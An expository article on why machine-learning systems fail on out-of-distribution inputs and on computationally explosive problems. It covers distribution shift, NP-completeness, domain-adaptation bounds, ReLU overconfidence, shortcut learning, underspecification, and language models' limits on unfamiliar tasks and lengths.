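# Out-of-distribution inputs and computational explosion as causes of failure in machine learning

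## What unfamiliar inputs and explosive computation are

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs out of examples. To make a program that tells buses from lorries, a programmer collects labelled photographs and runs a procedure that adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs agree with the labels, rather than writing the rules by hand. Such programs can fail because of wrong labels, bugs or a badly chosen objective, among other reasons. Two other causes have to do with the question the program is asked. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one so far from the training examples that they give no guidance about it. In a computational explosion, the program has all the information that determines the right answer, but working it out takes more steps than any computer could carry out.

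Suppose a delivery firm trains an image classifier on photographs of cars, buses, lorries and motorcycles, then gives it a picture of an auto-rickshaw. None of the classifier's four labels fits. A computer a thousand times faster would not help, because the training photographs and labels do not contain the information needed to identify the vehicle.

Now suppose the firm wants the shortest round trip through *n* stops and gives its route planner the distance between every two of them, which is all the information it needs. Starting from a fixed stop, a driver can visit the other *n* − 1 in (*n* − 1)! different orders, where (*n* − 1)! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n* − 1. Each loop has the same length in both directions, so there are (*n* − 1)!/2 round trips to compare. That is 181,440 for 10 stops and about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 20. A computer that measures a billion trips a second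 would finish the ten-stop problem in a fifth of a millisecond, but it would need nearly two years for 20 stops and almost ten million years for 25. A few hundred labelled pictures of auto-rickshaws would probably fix the classifier, but more data would not reduce the number of round trips.

### Learning from examples

Learning theory treats each example as a pair (*x*, *y*), an input and its label, and assumes that all pairs are drawn independently from one probability distribution, the training distribution. Training picks a function that makes few mistakes on the training pairs. But the builder cares about the error rate on new pairs, and usually estimates it by holding some examples back as a test set. If a classifier labels 95 per cent of 10,000 held-back images correctly, the standard error of that figure is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points, so the true accuracy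 is very likely within half a point of 95 per cent.

This guarantee is strong, but it covers only average accuracy on new images from the same distribution as the old ones. If one image in 100,000 shows an auto-rickshaw, a classifier that mislabels every one of them loses only a thousandth of a percentage point of accuracy, and a test set of 10,000 images most likely contains no auto-rickshaws. An OOD input is therefore one that is very unlikely under the training distribution, or of a kind absent from it. The threshold for "very unlikely" is a matter of choice, and borderline cases are common.

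### How data can change between training and use

Distribution shift is a wider notion, which *Shift Happens* (2021) defines as any change in the joint probability of inputs and labels. *Comments on Friedman's Method for Class Distribution Estimation* (2024) uses the same idea, with *P* for the training distribution and *Q* for the distribution the system encounters afterwards. *P* and *Q* can differ for several reasons.

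*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, *P*(*x*), while the probability of each label given the input, *P*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. The survey *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives the example of shoppers whose habits change with the seasons while fraudsters' methods do not.

The relation between inputs and labels may change instead, so that a pattern of purchases that was innocent last year now points to a stolen card. This is usually called concept shift or concept drift, and according to the survey it is the kind of shift that appears most often in the literature on card fraud. If only *P*(*y*|*x*) changes, the inputs look exactly as they did before, so nobody can detect the change without new labels.

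Sometimes only the frequency of the labels changes. Suppose fraud makes up one transaction in 1,000 during training and one in 100 later, while fraudulent purchases look the same as before. The correction in *Shift Happens*, which follows from Bayes' theorem, multiplies the old probability of each label by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to one. A purchase with a 10 per cent chance of being fraudulent under the old frequencies has a 53 per cent chance under the new ones. A classifier that keeps its old probabilities will therefore badly underestimate the risk, even though no individual purchase is unfamiliar. So a distribution can shift without producing any OOD inputs. OOD inputs can also appear without a shift, since rare inputs occasionally turn up in data whose distribution has not changed.

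The auto-rickshaw is an example of a new class. The Bayesian correction doesn't work for new classes, because their labels never appeared in training and the classifier has no probability for them to rescale.

### Growth rates and NP-complete problems

Computer scientists measure a method's efficiency by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, *n*. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. It runs in exponential time if the number of steps grows with *n* in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ. The number of possible round trips that visit each of *n* cities once grows even faster.

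| Size *n* | *n*³ | 2ⁿ | (*n* − 1)!/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 | 181,440 |
| 20 | 8,000 | about 1 million | 6.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| 30 | 27,000 | about 1.1 billion | 4.4 × 10³⁰ |
| 60 | 216,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 6.9 × 10⁷⁹ |

Computational explosion is growth in the number of steps a method needs, usually exponential, that makes even moderately large problems impractical to solve. Faster hardware helps little with exponential growth. On a computer a thousand times faster, a method that takes *n*³ steps can handle problems ten times as large, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps can handle problems with only about ten more items.

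Trying every possibility is rarely the best method. A planner can store the shortest partial route through each set of stops and build longer routes from those, which takes roughly *n*²2ⁿ steps. At a billion steps a second, a route with twenty stops needs about 420 million steps and takes less than a second. But the number of steps still grows exponentially, so sixty stops need about 4 × 10²¹ steps, which would take more than 100,000 years.

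The question of P versus NP is whether a still cleverer method would remove the explosion. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time, and NP is the class of those whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the gap with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a completed one takes seconds. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be assigned values that meet every condition in a given list. The obvious method tries all 2ⁿ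 assignments. The route planner's problem is also NP-complete when the distances are whole numbers and it is put as a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a round trip of at most 300 kilometres.

No one has published a polynomial-time method for any of these problems, or a proof that none exists. Basu and Sabin reported at the end of November 2026 that whether P equals NP was still an open question, and that most computer scientists believed it does not. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger conjecture. It states that 3SAT, a form of satisfiability with at most three variables in each condition, needs time of at least 2^(ε*n*) for some constant ε above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic put forward algorithms with a slightly slower growth rate. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) treats the hypothesis as refuted, while *Monotone Local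 Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) refers more cautiously to preprints that "claim to refute" it.

The choice of wording hardly matters in practice. The exponent in the new running time is of order *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*), which falls below *n* only very slowly, and Brunner and colleagues argue that an older and weaker conjecture survives, under which the exponent can never drop to a smaller fixed power such as *n*^0.99. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimated when the proved bound for Anthropic's algorithm would beat the best earlier methods. Even after improvements, the estimate was about 2⁴²⁰ conditions, a number with 127 digits, for formulas with as many conditions as variables. Majdoddin is the preprint's only author and used Claude models to search for proofs and draft text, so the exact figure calls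 for some caution, but it would have to be too high by more than a hundred orders of magnitude for the algorithm to be useful in practice.

NP-completeness concerns a problem's worst case. If P does not equal NP, every method for solving an NP-complete problem is slow on some instances (specific cases, such as one map to colour or one set of stops to visit), though those instances may be rare. If all the stops lie on a circle, for example, the shortest trip follows the circle, whether there are ten stops or ten thousand. How hard a typical instance is depends on the distribution the instances come from. A planner that solved all of last year's delivery rounds in seconds may be slower on different kinds of rounds, just as a classifier with a good test score may do worse on inputs unlike its test data. A long solution also does not imply a hard search. Adding up a thousand-line bill takes many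 steps, but each one follows from the last.

### Language models and the terms for their limits

A language model is a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable values, trained to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a body of text. It writes its answer one token at a time, with a limited amount of computation for each. Writing intermediate text before the answer, called a chain of thought, gives it more steps of computation. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

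Both causes of failure apply to language models, though each is less obvious than in a classifier or a route planner. The training text is vast and developers seldom publish it, so an outsider often cannot tell whether a question counts as an unfamiliar input. Computational explosion also limits these models, because a chain of thought of 100,000 tokens is too short to list even the 181,440 round trips through ten stops, so the model needs a shortcut or an outside program.

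A system that cannot answer well can abstain, which means giving no answer or handing the case to someone else. Coverage is the share of cases that the system does answer. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. Good calibration makes it easier to abstain at the right moments. Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own computation, that is, whether to go on, stop or change method.

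### Where the pairing comes from

Researchers worried about explosive computation long before they worried about unfamiliar inputs to neural networks. In 1972 the Science Research Council, the main funder of science in British universities, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of artificial intelligence. Much of the field then consisted of programs that searched through possible moves, proofs or plans. In *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, Lighthill (1973) singled out one general cause of the field's disappointments, a failure to recognise the implications of the "combinatorial explosion". He meant that the number of ways to group the items in a store of knowledge grows explosively as the store gets larger. In theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion rapidly cancelled out any advantage from faster computers.

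According to the overview in a later edition of the *Lighthill Report* (1973), the survey led the British academic establishment to lose confidence in the field for almost a decade. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known of the explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" ordinarily meant a device for reducing it. He conceded that some of them had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics. Lighthill also applied the idea too broadly. He blamed the explosion for the failure of programs that learned to recognise spoken words, which he thought feasible only for tiny vocabularies such as the ten digits. Systems trained on recorded speech have since learned to recognise far larger vocabularies.

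Lighthill also found that the programs that worked were those whose programmers had put in a great deal of detailed knowledge about one domain, an observation that has held up better. If he was right, the two causes of failure are connected, because domain knowledge keeps the search small, and a program lacks that knowledge when a problem is unfamiliar.

The explicit pairing of out-of-distribution inputs with computational explosion is recent. *Imagining and building wise machines*, a 2026 opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, lists seven ways in which a problem can be intractable, meaning that it does not yield to analytic techniques such as optimisation. Some problems involve values that share no common scale ("incommensurable") or outcomes that change the chooser's own preferences ("transformative"). In others, the possible outcomes cannot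 be listed ("radically uncertain"), small differences at the start have large effects ("chaotic"), or the underlying process changes over time ("nonstationary"). Problems can also be "out of distribution" or "computationally explosive". The May 2025 preprint defines the first as a situation far beyond one's experience or available data, and the second as one in which finding the optimal response would take infeasibly large computational resources.

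The article's example of an out-of-distribution situation is a leading cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history. The article is mainly about human wisdom and about metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, as a model for AI. It lists seven kinds of problem but reports no experiment in which these two kinds of failure share a mechanism or occur together. The categories also overlap somewhat, since a nonstationary process is one source of what machine learning calls distribution shift. There is still good reason to single out these two, because an experimenter can know the right answer beforehand and measure how often a system reaches it. The auto-rickshaw has a name and the twenty stops have a shortest round trip, whereas a clash of incommensurable values has no agreed right answer.

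## What a trained network does far from its training data

The training procedure does not fix a network's outputs on inputs unlike the training examples. Two versions of the delivery firm's classifier could agree on every car, bus, lorry and motorcycle but disagree on every auto-rickshaw. If auto-rickshaws have probability zero under the training distribution, both versions have the same training error, test error and expected error on future data from that distribution. Predicting what a network will do with unfamiliar inputs therefore requires knowing something about those inputs or about the function the network computes.

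### How far the error can rise

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a classifier's error on data unlike its training data. Their theorem covers problems with two labels, such as whether an email is spam. The source domain supplies the training examples, for instance the mail of a filter's current users. The target domain is where the classifier goes to work, for instance the mailbox of a new user. For every classifier *h* in a chosen family,

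εₜ(*h*) ≤ εₛ(*h*) + ½*d* + λ

Here εₜ(*h*) is the target error, which the builder wants to know, and εₛ(*h*) is the source error, which the builder can estimate with an ordinary test set.

The divergence *d* measures how much the two distributions of inputs differ, relative to this family of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and *d* is twice the largest gap between those fractions across all pairs. If one pair disagrees on 1 per cent of the old mail and 31 per cent of the new, and no pair has a wider gap, *d* is 0.6 and half of it is 0.3. Counting disagreements requires no labels, so a builder can estimate *d* from unlabelled mail.

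The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on the two domains that any single classifier can achieve. It is small if one classifier works well on both domains. If the new user wants to read exactly what the old users called spam, no classifier works for both, λ is large, and training on the old mail alone cannot be expected to produce a good filter for the new user.

The proof compares *h* with the best joint classifier, *h\**. On target data, *h* can be wrong only where *h\** is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of *d*, they disagree at most ½*d* more often on target data than on source data. On source data they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree there at most εₛ(*h*) + εₛ(*h\**) of the time. Adding these up gives the bound.

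With a source error of 0.05, a half-divergence of 0.3 and a λ of 0.04, the target error is at most 0.39. That is a weak guarantee for a filter with 95 per cent accuracy on its own test set, since tossing a coin has an error of 0.5. If the divergence reaches its maximum of 2, the bound is at least 1 and tells us nothing, because no error rate exceeds 1. The divergence is 2 when some pair of classifiers in the family agrees on all source inputs and disagrees on all target inputs, like the pair that differs only on auto-rickshaws. More flexible families are more likely to contain such a pair, and neural networks are very flexible.

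Estimating *d* from samples adds a further term, 4√((2*V* ln(2*m*) + ln(2/δ))/*m*). Here *m* is the number of unlabelled inputs from each domain, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and *V* is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For a *V* of 1,000, a δ of 0.05 and 100,000 inputs from each domain, this term alone is about 2, so the bound again rules out no error rate. Ten million inputs from each domain reduce the term to 0.23. Ben-David and colleagues also note that computing this kind of divergence exactly requires finding the classifier that best separates source inputs from target inputs, which is computationally intractable for most reasonable families, so they use an approximation.

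When the bound is empty, the error on unfamiliar data can still be low. Estimating it requires examining the function the network learned, because the error on familiar data and the difference between the inputs are not enough.

### Straight lines and rising confidence

Many networks are built from ReLUs (rectified linear units), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds fixed numbers called biases, and applies the ReLU to every result. These operations are linear apart from the switch at zero, so a ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region its output is a linear function plus a constant. The regions are convex, so a ray from the origin that leaves one never re-enters it. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually reaches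 a last one and stays there, and from then on the output changes linearly with distance along the ray.

That argument does not establish how far out the straight part begins. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that it can begin very near the data. They proved that the difference between the slope at distance *t* along a ray and its final value shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*. The proof covers only two-layer networks of infinite width, trained in infinitely small steps. But in experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range with an *R*² above 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit).

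Suppose a network learns *y* = *x*² from examples between −1 and 1, and continues beyond 1 in a straight line with the curve's slope at that point, 2. It predicts 5 at *x* = 3, where the right answer is 9, and 19 at *x* = 10, where the right answer is 100. In the experiments, ReLU networks failed in this way on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They did well on linear functions when the training inputs covered every direction from the origin, but made much larger errors when the training data kept one input constant or restricted some inputs to one sign. Networks with other activation functions also had limits. Those built on the hyperbolic tangent, for instance, extrapolated well only when the target was a hyperbolic tangent too.

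A classifier's linear outputs far from the training data make it nearly certain of its predictions. The classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. With two classes, the probability of the leading class is 1/(1 + e^(−*g*)), where *g* is the gap between the logits. On the last stretch of a ray, the gap grows in proportion to the distance *t*. If *g* = 0.5*t*, the confidence is 0.73 at *t* = 2, 0.993 at *t* = 10 and 0.99995 at *t* = 20. The confidence rises with distance even though the classifier has no more evidence at *t* = 20 than at *t* = 2.

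*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that this happens along almost every ray. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical weights in the outermost regions, a condition that a normally trained network almost always meets. A common correction for overconfidence, dividing all logits by a constant called the temperature, only moves the problem farther from the training data. With a temperature of 10, the classifier above reaches a confidence of 0.99995 at *t* = 200.

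The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values usually run only from 0 to 1. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until a network classified them with 99.9 per cent confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and 28.1 for one trained on photographed house numbers. Most of the resulting images had pixel values outside the permitted range. When the researchers forced the values back into that range, the networks were still more than 95 per cent confident on at least 98.7 per cent of the images.

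Ordinary unfamiliar photographs had a milder effect. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 0.949 on its own test images, 0.800 on house numbers and 0.738 on pictures of classrooms. The last two figures are still very high for pictures that mostly fit none of the network's ten labels. Spreading the probability evenly across the labels would give a confidence of 0.1.

### Drift towards a constant

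The fall in average confidence is part of a more general pattern. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on eight datasets and found that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions moved towards one fixed value. This value was often close to the best guess possible without using the input. For a standard classifier, that guess is the frequency of each label in the training data, so if a fifth of the delivery firm's training photographs show buses, the guess gives "bus" a probability of 20 per cent. For a network that predicts a number and minimises squared error, it is the average of the training labels.

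To measure unfamiliarity, the researchers trained a simple second classifier to tell each new dataset apart from the training data. Its score ran from 0.5, when the two were indistinguishable, to 1, when it could separate them perfectly. The new datasets included sketches in place of photographs, blurred faces, skin images from patients in another country, and reviews by different Amazon customers. The network's predictions generally came closer to the constant as the score rose. The Amazon result is weaker evidence because the researchers kept only the new reviews that the network had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so misclassified familiar reviews might have shown some of the same drift.

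Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the network's weights and biases. The weights of a trained layer respond mostly to the few directions in which the training examples have large components. An unfamiliar input tends to have less of its length in those directions, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the later layers. The biases, which are the same for every input, then dominate the output. When the researchers calculated what a network would produce if the signal in a late layer were exactly zero, the result closely matched the best blind guess. Networks that predicted a number with a margin of error also gave wider margins on unfamiliar inputs, as the best blind guess does, which shrinking outputs alone would not explain.

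They also proved that, for an idealised class of deep ReLU networks with inputs of limited size, the output becomes small whenever the signal in some layer falls outside a very narrow set of directions. Their measurements support the hypothesis that unfamiliar inputs produce such signals, but the theorem does not prove it.

This is compatible with the result of Hein and colleagues, which concerns an input's distance from the origin rather than its direction. Suppose the gap between two logits is 0.5*t* in a familiar direction, as before, and only 0.02*t* in an unfamiliar one. At an ordinary input size, say *t* = 20, the confidence is 0.99995 in the familiar direction and 0.60 in the unfamiliar one. If the input can keep growing in the unfamiliar direction, the gap reaches 20 at *t* = 1,000 and the confidence comes within about two billionths of 1. The same network's output can thus drift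 towards a constant at ordinary input sizes and become nearly certain at much larger ones. Images mostly stay at ordinary sizes because their pixels are bounded. A sum of money or a raw sensor reading may have no such limit, so a fraud classifier that takes the amount of a payment as a plain number could become nearly certain about an unfamiliar input.

Even at ordinary sizes, some unfamiliar inputs do not make predictions drift toward the constant. Adversarial images, which contain small changes chosen to cause errors, had stronger signals than normal test images and moved predictions away from the constant. Random specks had a similar effect on a network that estimated people's ages from their faces. Its estimates rose with the number of specks. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, an unfamiliar input will not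 produce drift when it contains a lot of a feature the network relies on.

A constant prediction is still usually wrong, but developers can train a network so that its constant prediction leads to a cautious choice. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action, with +1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common labels, the average reward for choosing any one label is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. A network whose predictions drift towards the averages therefore predicts −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so it abstains. In tests on four datasets, these networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar, and received more reward than standard classifiers, which almost never abstained. The researchers did not claim to beat the best existing methods.

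### Shortcuts

Low confidence gives some warning of failure, but a network can also fail because it relies on a feature that stops being informative. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the training distribution but fails on data from elsewhere. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the positions changed, because it had learned to use position. It could also have used shape, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules work on pictures with the original arrangement, so testing on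 those pictures could not have shown which one the network was using.

A network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays did worse on scans from a hospital system outside its training data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained the network on pooled scans from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2 per cent of scans showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2 per cent did. Their measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.931 on new scans from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on scans from Indiana, the third system.

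Much of the first figure came from the network recognising which hospital a scan came from. Ranking scans by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set, and a separate network could identify the hospital from the image in over 99.9 per cent of Mount Sinai and NIH scans. That information doesn't help rank scans from a single hospital, and the pooled network's AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. When Zech and colleagues sampled the training scans so that pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. When they made pneumonia roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the score on the pooled test set rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

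The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its scans showed pneumonia. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. But 0.931 is well above that range, and the sampling experiment makes the hospital's identity a convincing explanation for at least part of the drop from 0.931 to 0.815.

### When equally accurate networks disagree

In the pneumonia study, the shortcut improved the score on the pooled data, so a second network trained the same way would probably learn it too. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many predictors that do equally well on held-back data from the training distribution. Some of these predictors may work on data from other distributions and others may not,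 and the procedure has no way to select the ones that do.

The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is a standard epidemic model, with no neural network. It has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days *D* for which a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*, so the early data determine only this rate, not β and *D* separately. For example, β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 1.2 with *D* = 1 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day and fit the first weeks equally well. But under the model's equations, the first epidemic peaks with about 30 per cent of the population infected at once, and the second with about 1.5 per cent. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the model itself, so the model was exactly right, but they still found pairs whose peaks were orders of magnitude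 apart. The fitting procedure returned different pairs depending on the value of *D* it started from.

The same thing happened with real data. The researchers built 1,000 genetic scores that predict pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection from groups of closely correlated genetic variants. The scores were about equally accurate on held-back data from the mainly British training population, but their accuracy varied far more on people outside it. A score's accuracy in the first group was a poor guide to its accuracy in the second, with a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order in both. The researchers also trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. All 50 scored close to 75.9 per cent on the standard test, but it remained largely unclear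 how well such a network would do on shifted images.

Other work from those years is more encouraging. In 2021 Miller and colleagues reported a strong correlation between models' accuracy on familiar data and on shifted data, which they called "accuracy on the line". The two findings are compatible. Better models may well do better everywhere when the models compared range from poor to excellent, but when their test scores are nearly the same, the remaining differences can be mostly luck. Accuracy can also drop sharply on shifted data without weakening the correlation, as long as it drops for all the models together. So a test score may help a builder choose between a weak model and a strong one without predicting how well the strong one will perform in a new place.

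To find that out, somebody has to test it on data from the new place. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark for this purpose, built from shifts that occur in practice rather than ones researchers create by adding noise or rotating images. The Amazon reviews that Kang and colleagues used came from it, with different customers for training and testing.

### Wider data, invariance and adaptation

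The most direct remedy is to train on more varied examples. Xu and colleagues' results on linear functions show why variety matters more than volume. In *n* dimensions, an idealised ReLU network can learn a linear function everywhere from 2*n* examples, if they point both ways along each of *n* perpendicular directions. Any number of examples confined to a few directions may not be enough. Spurious associations reflect the same kind of gap in the data. If the training pictures show camels only in deserts, the network's output for a camel on grass depends on how it extrapolates. Collecting more pictures from the same sources does not fill the gap, and Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large datasets usually contain numerous shortcuts.

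Pooling data from the two hospitals probably did help in the pneumonia study, despite the shortcut. In Indiana, the network trained on both had an AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.756 for one trained only on Mount Sinai data and 0.725 for one trained only on NIH data. The confidence intervals overlap, so the order could be due to chance. Pooling certainly inflated the AUC on test data from those same two hospitals, which was 0.931. Another hospital that bought the system because of that score would have gotten worse performance than it expected.

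Builders can also train a network to be uncertain about meaningless images. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data, searched around each one for the variant that made the network most confident, and trained the network to spread its probability evenly across the classes for that variant. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers fell from 0.800 to 0.263, with no loss of accuracy on its own test images. Its confidence was still 0.764 on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs that look similar to the training data but have other labels, so the method worked better on images that looked less like the training data. Confidence still grew along rays, but the scaling factor needed to reach 99.9 per cent rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

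Domain generalisation methods take training data from several environments, such as several hospitals, and look for a rule that holds in all of them, in the hope that it will also hold in a new one. In the pneumonia data, such a method might rule out the hospital's identity as a shortcut, because it separates sick from healthy in the pooled data but not within either hospital. The method would not help against a shortcut that works in every training environment. If several rules hold equally well in all the environments, the choice between them is still underspecified.

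Sometimes a builder knows enough about a task to put the right rule into the network before training. Xu and colleagues did this with graph neural networks, which pass information between the connected points of a graph, such as a road map. They built a task's non-linear step into the architecture or the inputs, so that the networks had only linear steps to learn, and the networks predicted well on graphs of unseen sizes and structures. One of the tasks was finding shortest paths between points, a much easier problem than finding the shortest round trip. The approach depends on knowing the non-linear step, much as Lighthill's successful programs depended on what their programmers knew about one domain.

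Test-time adaptation adjusts the network during use, based on the unlabelled inputs it receives, without changing the training data. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the divergence in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, so a method can try to reduce it, for example by adjusting the network until its internal features have the same distribution on the training data and the new inputs. But λ depends on the target labels, which the method does not have, and it may rise as the divergence falls.

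Suppose a method made the features of Indiana's scans match those of Mount Sinai's exactly. Any classifier that uses those features would then flag the same share of scans in both places, though pneumonia appears in 34.2 per cent of scans at Mount Sinai and 1.0 per cent in Indiana. If it flagged the right share for Mount Sinai, at most one in 34 of the flagged scans in Indiana could show pneumonia. Whatever share it flagged, its error rates at the two sites would add up to at least 0.33, so λ would be at least 0.33 even though the divergence was zero. No one could detect this from the unlabelled scans. Adaptation of this kind is therefore safest when there is independent reason to think that the labels have kept their frequencies and their meaning, as when a hospital replaces its scanner but goes on treating the same patients.

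A modest number of labelled examples from the target domain avoids the guesswork. Ben-David and colleagues analysed training that gives weight α to the error on target examples and 1 − α to the error on source examples. This weighted error differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α)(½*d* + λ). More weight on the target examples therefore makes the difference between the domains matter less, but it also makes the result depend more on a small and noisy sample. The best weight depends on how many examples there are of each kind and how much the domains differ. In their sentiment classification experiments, intermediate weights did better than using only source data, only target data, or counting every example equally.

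## Language models on unfamiliar tasks, formats and lengths

When a language model has been trained on much of the web, an outsider can seldom tell how close an input is to the nearest training example, whereas whoever trains a pneumonia classifier knows which hospitals the scans came from. New wording is a poor guide to whether the model is on unfamiliar ground. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of twenty letters, so a request to reverse a random one is almost certainly new text, but the task is familiar. A question can also be unfamiliar in its topic, length, task structure or the combination of skills it needs, and it may be unfamiliar in only one of these respects.

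The ARC-AGI puzzles show how hard it is to be sure that a task is unfamiliar to a model. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, keeps the scored puzzles private and makes them differ from one another. Models receive the grids as arrays of digits. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colour code in its chain of thought, calling 3 green and 6 magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor any colours. The model was therefore already familiar with the format, even if the private puzzles may well have been new to it.

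Researchers try to ensure that test tasks are unfamiliar to a model in three main ways. They can train a small model from scratch on data they fully control, so that they know exactly what it has seen. They can rewrite known problems, for instance by changing the numbers in a word problem, though *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that this often leaves the path to the solution unchanged. Or they can create new tasks and keep them secret. Only the first method shows for certain what is unfamiliar to the model, but it usually requires models and tasks much simpler than the ones people care about.

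### An artificial language with two operations

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained language models on strings of capital letters and two operations. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A. F2 moves the first letter to the end. Told to apply F1 and then F2 to APPL, a model must write the intermediate string NCCY as its chain of thought and then the answer, CCYN. The models had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters (adjustable values).

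Zhao and colleagues found that models got the whole chain right every time on pairs of operations from the training data. After training on three of the four possible pairs, the models got only 0.01 per cent of chains entirely right on the fourth, although they had practised both of its operations. They got no chains entirely right when the test included an operation absent from training.

The errors closely matched patterns in the training data. A model trained only on F1 followed by F2 was asked to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It wrote the correct intermediate string, UHFC, but then applied F2 as in training and answered HFCU. When a model with the same training was tested on F2 followed by F1, it still applied F1 first, so every reasoning chain was wrong. Its final answers were all correct because the two operations give the same result in either order. When the researchers paired F2 with reversing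 the string, where the order does matter, the answers were all wrong too.

These failures are striking, but the training data made them more likely. With only two operations, leaving out "F1 twice" means that F2 follows F1 in every training example that begins with F1. A model can therefore ignore the second instruction whenever the first is F1 and still make no training errors. This is the same kind of shortcut as the position of the stars and moons in the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. With fifty operations and a thousand pairs, the rule "follow the second instruction" would be a much simpler way to fit the data than a list of exceptions. The experiment shows that writing out the steps does not by itself make a model follow the instructions, but it is weak evidence about models trained on more varied data.

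Changes in length were just as damaging. Models trained on four-letter strings got nothing exactly right on strings of two, three, five or six letters, and often wrote four letters regardless. Their outputs got gradually worse as the length moved further from four. The normalised edit distance, roughly the share of characters that would have to change to make the output correct, was 0.18 for five letters and 0.33 for six.

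Zhao and colleagues relate such results to a bound similar to that of Ben-David and colleagues, but based on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. This bound becomes uninformative in the same way. The four-letter training data contain no five-letter strings, so the distance is already at its maximum for five letters and is no larger for six or fifty. The bound therefore cannot explain why six letters are harder than five.

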